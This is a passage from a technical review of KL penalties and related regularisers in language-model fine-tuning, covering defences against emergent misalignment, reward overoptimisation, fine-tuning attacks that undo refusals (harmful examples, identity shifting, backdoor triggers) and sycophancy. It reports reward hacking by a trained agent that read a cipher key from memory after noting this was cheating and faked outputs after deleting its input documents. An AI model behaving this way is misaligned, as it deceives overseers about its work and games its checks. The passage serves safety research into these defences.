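An improved version of interleaving picks examples by perplexity gap, which measures how much less probable a good answer is under misaligned models than under the original model. The team scored each candidate with models deliberately misaligned on the other three harmful datasets, so the selection did not require seeing the customer's data. They also removed refusals because these made the trained model less coherent.

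The table gives results for each defence at the strength the team chose, with safety data equal to 5% of the training set. The first three columns are averages over the four harmful datasets on the 7B model. All figures are percentages, and a dash marks a combination the team did not test.

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent answers | Faroese score | GSM8K after GRPO |
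|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL term | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Feature-space distance | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 | 39.5 | – |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Random safety data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Selected safety data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 40.3 | – |

Only the KL term prevented the model from learning the altered operators. With every other defence, the model scored between 28% and 40% on those problems.

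The feature-space penalty had almost no effect at any strength the team tried. Persona vectors gave the lowest broad misalignment, but they also reduced narrow learning on three of the four datasets and failed under GRPO. At the strength used elsewhere in the study, accuracy fell from 66% to 38%. At a fifth of that strength, it stayed at 66%, so the model gained nothing from training. This is probably because in RL the model learns from answers it writes itself, and a model steered towards evil rarely writes a correct solution. In supervised training, the dataset supplies the answers. The inoculation prompt also asks for bad behaviour, but it did not cause this failure.

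Kaczér and colleagues prefer the selected safety data, which prevented about 95% of the broad misalignment and left narrow learning intact. The method also needs little compute, since they estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates would take about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for a hundred fine-tuning runs.

Its main weakness is incoherence. With selected data, 11–15% of answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 1% for the original model. Most of this came from the harmful training data, which the safety examples did not fully counteract. Random examples could make incoherence worse. On legal data, raising their share to 20% increased incoherent answers to 33%, from 23% with no defence. The 32B model also needed more safety data. After medical training, its broad misalignment was 8% with 5% selected examples and about 1% with 20%.

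The selected examples are chosen using information about which changes are harmful, which no value of λ can provide. That information comes from a comparison with misaligned models, so someone must already have examples of such models.

Nearly all these scores come from single runs on models that are small by 2026 standards. When the team checked a subset of answers with a stronger judge, GPT-4o, some scores shifted but the ranking of the defences held. Differences of one or two points between defences mean little, but the collapse on altered operators and the failure of persona vectors under GRPO are too large to be noise.

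### Stronger penalties and the true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already examined whether a stronger KL penalty gives a better model or only a less trained one. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by this model. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model's score, the proxy reward, and measured how the gold reward changed.

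The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. For RL, the gold reward R followed the curve

R = d · (a − b · log d), with d = √KL

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The peak is at log d = a/b − 1, and further training beyond it makes the model worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. That 2024 paper also found that a correction for response length did not remove the decline.

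When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A run with a strong penalty followed the same curve as a run without one but settled at an earlier point. They compare this to early stopping, or ending a run before it has fully optimised its score. At a given divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards was larger than in runs without a penalty. They therefore left the penalty out of their other RL experiments.

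If that result is general, a stronger penalty helps only a run that would otherwise go past the peak, and hurts one that would have stopped before it. A developer would need some measure of true quality to tell which kind of run they have. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also note that PPO already limits how fast the policy moves away from its own recent versions, and they do not know why this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

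A KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Gao and colleagues found that RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-N selection, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised.

### Preserving old skills with old data

OpenAI had a different problem with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that RLHF made the model worse at several standard language tasks. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 69.8 with a few examples in the prompt, and the RLHF version scored 52.0.

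The team tried two remedies on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. One was to raise β to as high as 2, a hundred times their default, with the original GPT-3 model as the reference. The scores on SQuADv2 and on DROP, another reading test, never fully recovered, and the reward on validation prompts fell sharply.

The other remedy was to keep training on ordinary text during RL. This adds a term to the objective:

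J(π) + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

Here z is a passage from the pretraining data and γ sets the weight of the new term. With a large enough γ, the 1.3B model recovered on both tests and lost little reward. In the 175B model, the same term brought the SQuADv2 score back to 69.9, slightly above GPT-3's. The DROP score rose from 27.8 to 33.3, still below GPT-3's 35.3.

The KL penalty probably did worse than the added text because OpenAI measured it on customers' prompts, which were mostly requests to write or brainstorm, while the lost skills included reading comprehension. The added text trains the model on a much wider range of material. Kaczér and colleagues' safety data worked in a similar way, though their aim was to prevent new harm and OpenAI's was to keep old skills.

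The InstructGPT team still kept a small KL penalty alongside the pretraining data. In human ratings, models trained with β = 0 and β = 2 both did poorly, and the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, because when every run has the same length, a small penalty can produce a better final model by stopping it nearer the peak.

### Why reasoning pipelines dropped the penalty

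In RLVR, many developers instead set β to zero. An influential example is *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from near 0% to 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. *DAPO* omits the KL term on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length must move far from its starting point, so restricting that movement is unnecessary. It also uses an automatic check instead of a reward model, so one of the usual reasons for a penalty does not apply.

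Removing the KL term in *DAPO* was a design choice more than an experimental finding. The paper reports how the score rose from 30% to 50% as the team added other changes one at a time, but it does not test the removal of the KL term separately. *Echo Chamber* (2025) compares PPO with β = 0 and β = 0.001 on models with 150 million parameters that learned mathematics from a mixture of sources. The two settings performed about equally well. In both cases the model came to write nearly all its solutions in the format of one source, and only a higher coefficient prevented this. Removing a penalty with a coefficient as small as 0.001 may therefore make little difference.

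*DAPO* still limits each update through clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one round of training. For increases, the threshold is 28%. But clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the latest samples, which changes every round, so it slows the policy's drift without limiting its total size. A token that gained the full 28% each time could go from 1% to 85% in eighteen rounds. As Dymetman points out, an objective with β = 0 does not refer to the original model, so the policy can lose that model's knowledge.

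*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long responses, removes the KL penalty, as *DAPO* did before it. Several developers of larger models have also removed it.

### What the 2026 reports say

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model from China, states that the developers removed the KL term from reasoning RL "to accelerate RL improvement". The report also describes what they did about lost skills. After separate stages of RL for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, a final stage trains the model to match its own earlier checkpoints, each on the kind of prompt that checkpoint had trained on. The score for each token is

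log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The developers removed the KL penalty from reasoning RL and later used KL divergence to repair the damage. The training signal for the repair, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the negative of the policy's KL divergence from a teacher. The teachers were checkpoints that had already learned the new skills.

According to Lambert, the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 also have no KL penalty or reference model. He argues that for agents that take many steps, drift from the starting model is a less pressing problem than mismatches between the model that generates responses and the model being updated. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they run on different software, and the samples may also come from an older version of the policy. Over twenty or more steps, these mismatches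 can make training collapse. *GLM-5* deals with this by ignoring any token whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two.

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) also used β = 0 in *Tmax* to train agents that use the command line. Lambert, who worked on the project, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out. Their 9-billion-parameter model reached 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best result among open models of its size.

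Without a penalty, the outcome of training depends on the checker. When Ivison and colleagues had a language model review their 14,601 original tasks, it flagged 76% as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution. The team repaired 12,440 tasks, kept the 1,125 in which the model had found no fault, and dropped the rest. A model trained on the resulting set scored 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier benchmark of the same kind, compared with 59.8% for one trained on the tasks before repair.

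A brief inspection of the trained model still found two clear cases of reward hacking, which means gaining reward without doing the intended task. When asked to break a cipher, the model read the secret key from the program's memory after noting in its reasoning that this was cheating. In the other case, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, then created placeholders and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero on the benchmark. The team did not report a similar inspection of a model trained with a penalty, so we cannot tell from these cases whether a penalty would have helped.

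Some recipes from 2026 keep the KL term. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), which trains a model on a single hard problem while trying to solve it, uses a coefficient of 0.1 in almost all its applications. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trained a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries, found the penalty useful early in training. Without a penalty, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon levelled off. With β set to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept improving well past the earlier plateau.

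*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise found that lowering β during training worked better than keeping it fixed, though not as well as periodically resetting the reference model. Such a schedule changes the penalty's strength over time, but at each step it still applies the same coefficient to every prompt and token.

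## Can the penalty's strength vary by token, prompt or risk?

A developer can replace the single β with a coefficient that depends on the token, the prompt or an estimate of risk. Some such designs have preserved refusals of harmful requests while hindering useful learning less than a uniform coefficient does. But most base the coefficient on how uncertain or influential a token is, which does not show whether a change there would be harmful.

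### Where training changes a model

RL changes most next-token probabilities very little, which is one reason to vary the penalty by token. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it by RLVR. One was trained with the DAPO recipe, which has no KL term, and the other with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that constrains updates more tightly. The team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each trained model's next-token distribution and the original model's at every position in the trained model's answers to AIME 2024 problems. This divergence is a symmetric relative of the KL divergence and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69.

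The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL, so changes can be sparse even without a KL penalty. The two recipes also clip updates differently, so the gap between them does not isolate the penalty's effect. Across two DAPO runs on a 7B model, lowering the upper clipping threshold from 28% to 20% made the changes sparser but the largest ones larger. Supervised fine-tuning of the 32B model changed many more positions than RL did.

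The few large changes accounted for the gain in accuracy. When the team let the original model write most of a response and swapped in a small share of the RL model's token choices, accuracy rose towards the RL model's level. When they put a similarly small number of the original model's choices into the RL model's responses, accuracy fell back to the original model's level.

On average, the divergence was highest at the start of a response, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly again at the end, where it formats the answer and stops. But individual responses varied a lot, with large changes scattered throughout. A list of words would not locate these changes either. "The" was among the most common tokens where divergence was high, but the two models hardly differed at most of its occurrences.

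In these runs the large changes were improvements, so a penalty aimed at the positions that changed most would have suppressed the gains. In other cases a large change can be harmful. The first few words can determine whether a model complies with a dangerous request, so a switch from refusal to compliance could appear as large changes at just as few positions.

### What a token-level coefficient can change

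With a separate coefficient βₜ at each position, the objective becomes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − Σₜ βₜ · log( π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ]

If every token v had its own reward rₜ(v), the ideal policy at position t would be the familiar formula applied to one token, as Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) show in *Se-DPO*:

π⋆(v) = π₀(v) · exp( rₜ(v)/βₜ ) / Zₜ

If two candidate tokens have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model at any βₜ. If their rewards differ, βₜ controls how much the higher-reward token gains on the other, but not which one gains. To protect against harm and preserve useful learning, a rule for choosing βₜ must therefore tighten the penalty where the reward is wrong and loosen it where the reward is right.

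### Loosening the penalty where the reference model is unsure

*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) weakens the penalty at tokens where the reference model is uncertain. They trained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out each step. They then used RL to teach it to add longer numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

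Success depended on a few "critical tokens" at the steps that handled the extra digits, where the model tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. An error at these tokens always led to a wrong answer, and the model was much less certain there than elsewhere.

Their penalty multiplies each token's log-ratio by a measure of the reference model's certainty:

wₜ = ( 1 − Hₜ/H_max )ᵏ

Hₜ is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, H_max is the highest entropy the vocabulary allows, and k is a number the developer chooses. The weight is 1 where the reference model puts all its probability on one token. If the probability is split evenly between two characters in a vocabulary of 32, Hₜ/H_max is log 2/log 32, or 0.2, and at k = 10 the weight falls to 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the same split gives a weight of 0.55, so a model with a larger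 vocabulary would need a different k.

In the main test, a model that had learned sums of up to seven digits was trained on eight-digit sums. It learned much better with the weighted penalty than with the standard one. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back to its starting level. The weighted penalty kept its advantage over a wide range of k.

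Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not address overconfidence. On Kaczér and colleagues' altered arithmetic, the reference model was presumably almost certain of the old answers, so the weight would be close to 1 and the penalty would block learning much as a uniform penalty did. The DAPO model in *Sparse but Critical* also changed some tokens that the original model had been confident about.

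The reference model can also be uncertain at tokens where a change would be harmful. If it refuses a borderline request 60% of the time, its first word is uncertain, and the rule weakens the penalty at the point that determines whether the policy refuses or complies.

### Should important tokens be freer or more restricted?

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the policy closer to the reference model on important tokens. In DPO, the policy's own log-ratios act as the reward, so the tokens that matter most to a preference dominate that reward. The paper argues that this makes them especially prone to reward hacking.

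Their method, AttentionPO, measures importance by asking the reference model which of two responses is better. It records how much attention the one-token verdict gives to each token of the responses, then repeats the question with the order reversed and averages the results. After rescaling, the weights aₜ for a response of T tokens add up to 1, and the penalty is

β · T · Σₜ aₜ · log( π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

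If every token has the same weight, the result is the ordinary penalty. In one training set, preferred responses averaged 269 tokens, and the heaviest token in each had an average weight of 0.124, about 33 times what it would have been with equal weights. These runs used a β of 0.005, so the coefficient for such a token was about 0.17.

The most heavily weighted tokens included "True", "Neutral", "No" and "doesn", which help a judge identify the claims in a response. This is useful for comparing answers, but the claims in a harmful answer can be just as clear as those in a good one. AttentionPO beat SimPO, another variant of DPO, by up to 4% on AlpacaEval. That benchmark tests general instruction-following, so the result does not show whether the tighter restriction prevented reward hacking.

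*Se-DPO* instead learns the allocation during training. A small network gives each token a "credit" based on the current size of its log-ratio and the reference model's entropy. Credits average 1 within each response, and all equal 1 during a warm-up period. *Se-DPO* argues that credits should be updated because a token's importance shifts as the model learns. In one run, only about a third of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early on were still there at the end.

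The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using preferences from one reward model. "Fixed credit" is a version that does not update the credits.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Fixed credit | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

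The learned credits greatly improved scores on two benchmarks, but on MT-Bench the model scored lower than before preference training. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 8.3 on MT-Bench with the learned credits, compared with 7.9 with DPO. None of these benchmarks measures safety.

This rule leads to a training loss of the same form as AttentionPO's, although the two rules are stated as opposites. Zhao and colleagues define credit as β/βₜ, so a token with more credit has a smaller coefficient and more freedom to move. Both losses multiply an important token's log-ratio by a larger number, and they differ mainly in how that number is set.

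The algebra supports the AttentionPO description. Rearranging the formula for π⋆ gives a token reward of βₜ · log(π⋆/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every candidate token. Multiplying the log-ratio by 1.5 therefore corresponds to a coefficient of 1.5β, not β/1.5.

But in DPO a larger weight also strengthens the push from the preference data. If two tokens have weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the first update pushes the heavier token's log-probability three times as strongly. The heavier token may well move further, as Zhao and colleagues intend. In RL the reward is separate from the penalty, so a larger coefficient only holds the token closer to the reference model.

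The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust the reward. Vassoyan and colleagues could check each sum exactly, so weakening the penalty at the decisive tokens let the model correct its mistakes. AttentionPO was designed with an imperfect reward in mind, which makes a weaker penalty at such tokens dangerous. A measure of importance cannot distinguish the word that turns a refusal into compliance from the word that turns a wrong answer into a right one, because both are important.

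### Protecting the start of a refusal

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) set the coefficient by token position because they had found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful requests. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate rose to 42%, and with ten tokens it reached 52%.

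Fine-tuning can easily undo a refusal that depends on so few tokens, even when the data is harmless. Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but answers in many datasets begin without a greeting. Training on those answers therefore produces large updates to the opening tokens, which probably disturb refusals too. After ten steps of training on Samsum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22%.

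The proposed defence changes the supervised loss to

loss = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log ρₜ )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and ρₜ is the current model's probability of the training token divided by the original aligned model's. The gradient equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by

2 / ( 1 + ρₜ^βₜ )

This factor is 1 at the start of training, when the two models agree, and shrinks as the training token becomes more likely. Qi and colleagues used βₜ = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The table shows how much of the ordinary gradient remains at each setting.

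| Position | βₜ | Token twice as likely | 10 times as likely | 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 83% | 48% | 18% |
| 2–5 | 2 | 40% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 6 onwards | 0.1 | 97% | 89% | 77% |

The factor only slows the change, whereas an explicit KL term would pull the model back toward the reference. Qi and colleagues also derive the loss from a KL-regularised RL objective with a separate coefficient for each token position.

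They tested it against fine-tuning attacks. One trained the model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Another, called identity shifting, taught the model to present itself as an absolutely obedient agent. The table compares the position-based setting with uniform ones on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack columns show the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, and the last column comes from separate runs on school mathematics.

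| Setting | Harmful examples | Identity shifting | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9 | 79.5 | 41.7 |
| Uniform, β = 0.1 | 86.2 | 41.6 | 39.4 |
| Uniform, β = 0.5 | 7.2 | 17.1 | 34.8 |
| Uniform, β = 2 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Strong on the first five tokens | 4.6 | 8.1 | 37.4 |

The strongest uniform setting was the safest, but it left the model almost unable to solve the problems. The position-based setting was safer and more accurate than the best uniform compromise, β = 0.5. The improvement was a few points on harmful examples and mathematics, and larger on identity shifting. A backdoor attack, in which a secret phrase triggers harmful answers, succeeded 11% of the time with the position-based setting and 24% with the uniform one.

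Some of the protection came from raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Because the factor starts at 1, the constraint does nothing until the model has moved from its starting point. Without this warm-up, identity shifting succeeded 70% of the time instead of 8%. On Samsum, nearly all the protection came from the warm-up, which lowered the rate of harmful answers from 23% to 4% under ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint without the warm-up left the rate at 23%.

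This signal relates to safety, unlike uncertainty or importance, because it reflects where these models decide to refuse. But it does not show whether a particular refusal is right, so the constraint also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests. The constraint would also offer little protection against harm that follows an ordinary opening, such as a security flaw far into a program.

### Later tests and safety-related tokens

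The first-tokens constraint did worse in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, where Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, PACT, which applies a KL term only to tokens associated with refusal. They fine-tuned newer models on 4,500 ordinary examples mixed with 500 harmful ones.

PACT finds these tokens by giving harmful prompts to a safety-trained model and to the base model it came from. It averages the difference between the two models' probabilities for each token and keeps the 50 tokens whose probability safety training raised most. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten included "I", "cannot", "provide" and "but".

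Without any changes to token probabilities, 33.5% of harmful prompts succeeded on the base model. Adding 5 to the logit of each of these 50 tokens (the score that determines its probability) cut this to 0.5%, and blocking the tokens raised it to 41.5%. The same changes to random tokens made almost no difference. However, adding 5 to a logit multiplies a token's odds by about 148, and the test did not measure whether the model could still answer ordinary questions.

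The first three columns of the table show the percentage of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that succeeded after training on GSM8K with the harmful examples mixed in. The last three show GSM8K accuracy.

| Model | Ordinary: harmful | First tokens: harmful | PACT: harmful | Ordinary: accuracy | First tokens: accuracy | PACT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 81.7 | 56.0 | 80.9 |
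| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 78.5 | 0 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.0 | 34.5 | 4.0 | 46.4 | 43.7 | 44.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.0 | 42.5 | 14.5 | 75.7 | 78.6 | 79.8 |

The first-tokens constraint kept Qwen from improving on the 56.6% it had scored in mathematics before fine-tuning, and most harmful requests still succeeded. On Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma, the constraint at least halved the number of harmful requests that succeeded. The models, data and training method differed from Qi and colleagues', and the warm-up results suggest that such details matter.

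Another possible explanation is that refusals in some models extend deeper into a response. Qi and colleagues deepened Llama-2's refusals by training it on examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. This training cut the success rate of attacks that supply the first five tokens of a harmful answer from 42% to 3%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar change from a staged version of DPO, which suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. In models like these, a constraint that is strong only on the first five tokens would leave much of the safety training weakly protected.

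PACT's results do not depend mainly on restricting the KL term to a few tokens. Wang and colleagues added PACT's parts one at a time while training Qwen2.5-7B to classify news articles, again with 10% harmful data.

| Version | HarmBench success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KL term on the whole vocabulary | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| KL term on 50 safety tokens only | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| More weight on the strongest safety tokens | 51.5% | 89.2% |
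| Reference model also run without the prompt | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| Its influence reduced later in the response | 13.5% | 89.1% |

Restricting the term to 50 tokens lowered HarmBench success by only four points. Changing what the term compares the model with helped most. On a harmful training example, the reference model is given a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, which can make it less likely to refuse. PACT therefore runs the reference model a second time without the request and mixes the two predictions.

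PACT also gives the strongest safety tokens extra weight in the reference distribution but not in the model's own. The term can therefore push the model to favour these tokens more than the reference model did. This may be why Llama-3.1-8B's HarmBench rate fell from 9.5% before fine-tuning to 0% afterwards. The benchmarks did not test whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

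### Setting the strength by risk

A more direct approach is to estimate the risk of each example and strengthen the penalty when the estimate is high. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) set the strength from a risk score, which comes either from a judge or from the model's internal activations. In its simplest form, with a score s between 0 and 1, the coefficient is

β(s) = β_low + s · ( β_high − β_low )

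Suppose a behaviour has a 1% probability under the reference model and earns 0.5 more reward than the alternatives. With β_low = 0.1 and β_high = 1, the ideal optimum gives the following rates.

| Risk score | β | Rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6% |

The rates are the same for a harmful behaviour and a useful one, so only the score can make the penalty selective. If a dangerous prompt gets a score of 0, the harmful behaviour grows to 60%. If a harmless prompt gets a score of only 0.1, a useful behaviour reaches 12% instead of 60%, because growth depends on 1/β, which falls steeply at first as the score rises. Scores slightly too high on harmless prompts could therefore prevent much of the learning.

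Most of the remaining harm can also come from the few dangerous prompts that the score misses. If the score is 1 on 95% of dangerous prompts and 0 on the rest, the harmful behaviour appears on average in 4.6% of responses to dangerous prompts, and about two-thirds of those responses come from the prompts the score missed.

The source of the risk score also matters. A judge can detect harm that the reward does not capture, but if the same judge also supplies the reward, a response that fools it will often get both a high reward and a low risk score. A classifier that reads activations depends on its training examples, and fine-tuning may change the activations it reads.

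PACT contains a milder form of risk gating. To decide how far to rely on the prediction made without the request, it counts how many of the 50 safety tokens are needed to cover 90% of their combined probability. A confident refusal needs only a few. If I is this number divided by 50, the share given to the prediction without the request is

c = σ( I_model − I_no prompt )

Both values of I lie between 0.02 and 1, so c ranges only from 0.27 to 0.73, and it equals 0.5 when the two are the same. The score can adjust the mixture but not switch it off, which limits both the damage from a wrong score and how selective the method can be. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that the KL term was much larger on harmful examples than on ordinary ones, although the method had no labels to tell them apart.

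A developer could also set β by domain, which is easier to identify than risk. Kaczér and colleagues' results suggest this could be useful, since the same KL term that blocked redefined arithmetic did not hurt learning in Faroese. β could be close to zero for tasks that require the model to depart from its earlier behavior, and higher for open-ended conversation. But β would still be uniform within each domain, so a correct program and one tailored to the visible tests would get the same β, because both answer a coding prompt.

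Setting the penalty's strength by each prompt's risk score has the same limit. All responses to a prompt share one coefficient, so if a correct response and an incorrect one earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the ideal optimum is the same as in the reference model, whatever the risk score.

### Penalising only the shift between good and bad

The penalty could instead depend on how much total probability the policy gives to bad responses. *Rate or Fate?* separates this part of the KL divergence from the rest. It is the two-outcome term d(b ‖ b₀), where b is the probability of a bad response under the policy and b₀ its probability under the reference model. The rest comes from changes in the relative probabilities of the good responses (KL_good) and of the bad ones (KL_bad). If these relative probabilities stay fixed, the derivative of the full divergence with respect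 to b is

log[ b/(1 − b) ] − log[ b₀/(1 − b₀) ] − KL_good + KL_bad

The penalty pushes b up when this is negative and down when it is positive. The full penalty can therefore make bad responses more common just because the good ones have become less varied.

Suppose half of the reference model's responses are bad and the other half are divided equally among ten correct solutions. If training moves all the probability of the correct solutions onto one of them, KL_good equals log 10, or about 2.3. With that concentration fixed, the divergence is smallest when b, the share of bad responses, is 10/11. The penalty therefore pushes that share from 50% towards 91%, because the reference model gave the one remaining solution a probability of only 5%, compared with 50% for the bad responses together.

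*Rate or Fate?* predicts this concentration for GRPO without a KL term when the checker is better than chance. The most common correct solution displaces the other correct ones, while the probability of a wrong answer spreads out across the wrong answers. A full KL penalty would also resist the concentration, so the effect in a real run would be smaller than in the example.

Penalising only d(b ‖ b₀) would remove this side effect. The penalty would depend only on the total share of bad responses, so the model could settle on one good solution or change its style without being penalised. Like the full penalty, it would still penalise improvement on the reference model, unless the developer applied it only when b exceeds b₀. The experiments in *Rate or Fate?* used no KL penalty, so they test none of these versions.

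Calculating b requires knowing which responses are bad. If the checker's verdict were used, the errors it accepts would count as good, and a penalty on d(b ‖ b₀) alone would let them replace correct responses without increasing the penalty. That would be worse than the full penalty, which at least ties the frequency of these errors, relative to correct responses, to the reference model's.

A separate classifier could supply the missing information, but it would have to be very accurate when bad responses are rare. Suppose 1% of responses are bad, and the classifier flags 80% of those and 5% of the good ones. It would then flag 5.75% of all responses, and 86% of the flagged responses would be good.

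## Can a separate term target a named behaviour?

A developer can keep the KL penalty for general stability and add a separate penalty for one harmful behaviour. The added term can make a harmful response less likely relative to a good one that earns the same reward, which no value of β can do. But the developer has to name the behaviour in advance and find a way to detect it, and other harms can still increase.

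With the extra term, the objective becomes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − λ · f(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here f(x, y) is 1 if a detector flags the response for the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At the ideal optimum, the term divides the probability of every flagged response by exp(λ/β) relative to unflagged ones.

On the earlier prompt where correct responses and accepted errors each start at 10%, the KL penalty alone leaves them at about 50% each at β = 0.1. Adding a penalty with λ = 1 on errors flagged by a perfect detector makes more than 99.9% of responses correct. Setting β according to each prompt's risk could not achieve this.

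### The smallest correction for sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues work out how large such a penalty must be to stop RLHF from increasing sycophancy. They require that, on each prompt where the user states or implies something false, the trained policy agrees with the user no more often than the reference model does. Among the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF optimum, π⋆.

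That policy also scores highest on the original RLHF objective among the policies that meet the condition, because the objective equals −β · KL(π ‖ π⋆) plus a constant.

Their Theorem 6 gives the solution. It can be derived from the three-part formula for the KL divergence, with p as the reference model's rate of agreement and q⋆ as the rate under π⋆:

1. If q⋆ is no higher than p, then π⋆ already meets the condition and needs no correction.
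2. Otherwise, split KL(π ‖ π⋆) into d(q ‖ q⋆), where q is the new rate of agreement, and two terms for changes within the agreeing and the disagreeing responses. Keeping the proportions within each group as they are in π⋆ makes those two terms zero.
3. The remaining term, d(q ‖ q⋆), shrinks as q rises towards q⋆. The best permitted value is therefore the highest one, q = p.
4. RLHF multiplied the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing and disagreeing responses. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing response multiplies the odds by exp(−λ/β). To cancel the increase, set

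λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is smaller than m₀.

Suppose every agreeing response gets 0.5 more reward than every disagreeing one. Then m₁/m₀ is exp(0.5/β), and λ is 0.5 whatever β is. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time and β is 0.5, ordinary RLHF raises the rate to 40%, and the penalty returns it to 20%. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of any two agreeing responses, or of any two disagreeing ones, so RLHF can still teach the model to correct people more clearly or politely.

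The penalty λ has to be set more accurately when β is small. At β = 0.1, setting λ to 0.4 instead of 0.5 would let agreement rise from 20% to 40%, and setting it to 0.6 would lower agreement to 8%. The lower rate would be welcome if the detector were reliable, but the penalty would no longer be the smallest correction. The theorem's correction is meant only to prevent an increase, so it leaves the reference model's own sycophancy in place.

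When rewards vary within a group, the gap between the groups' average rewards can be a poor guide to λ. In the earlier example where a few sycophantic responses earned 5, the formula gives a λ of 1.70 at β = 0.5, even though corrections had the higher average reward. Someone who looked only at the averages would add no penalty.

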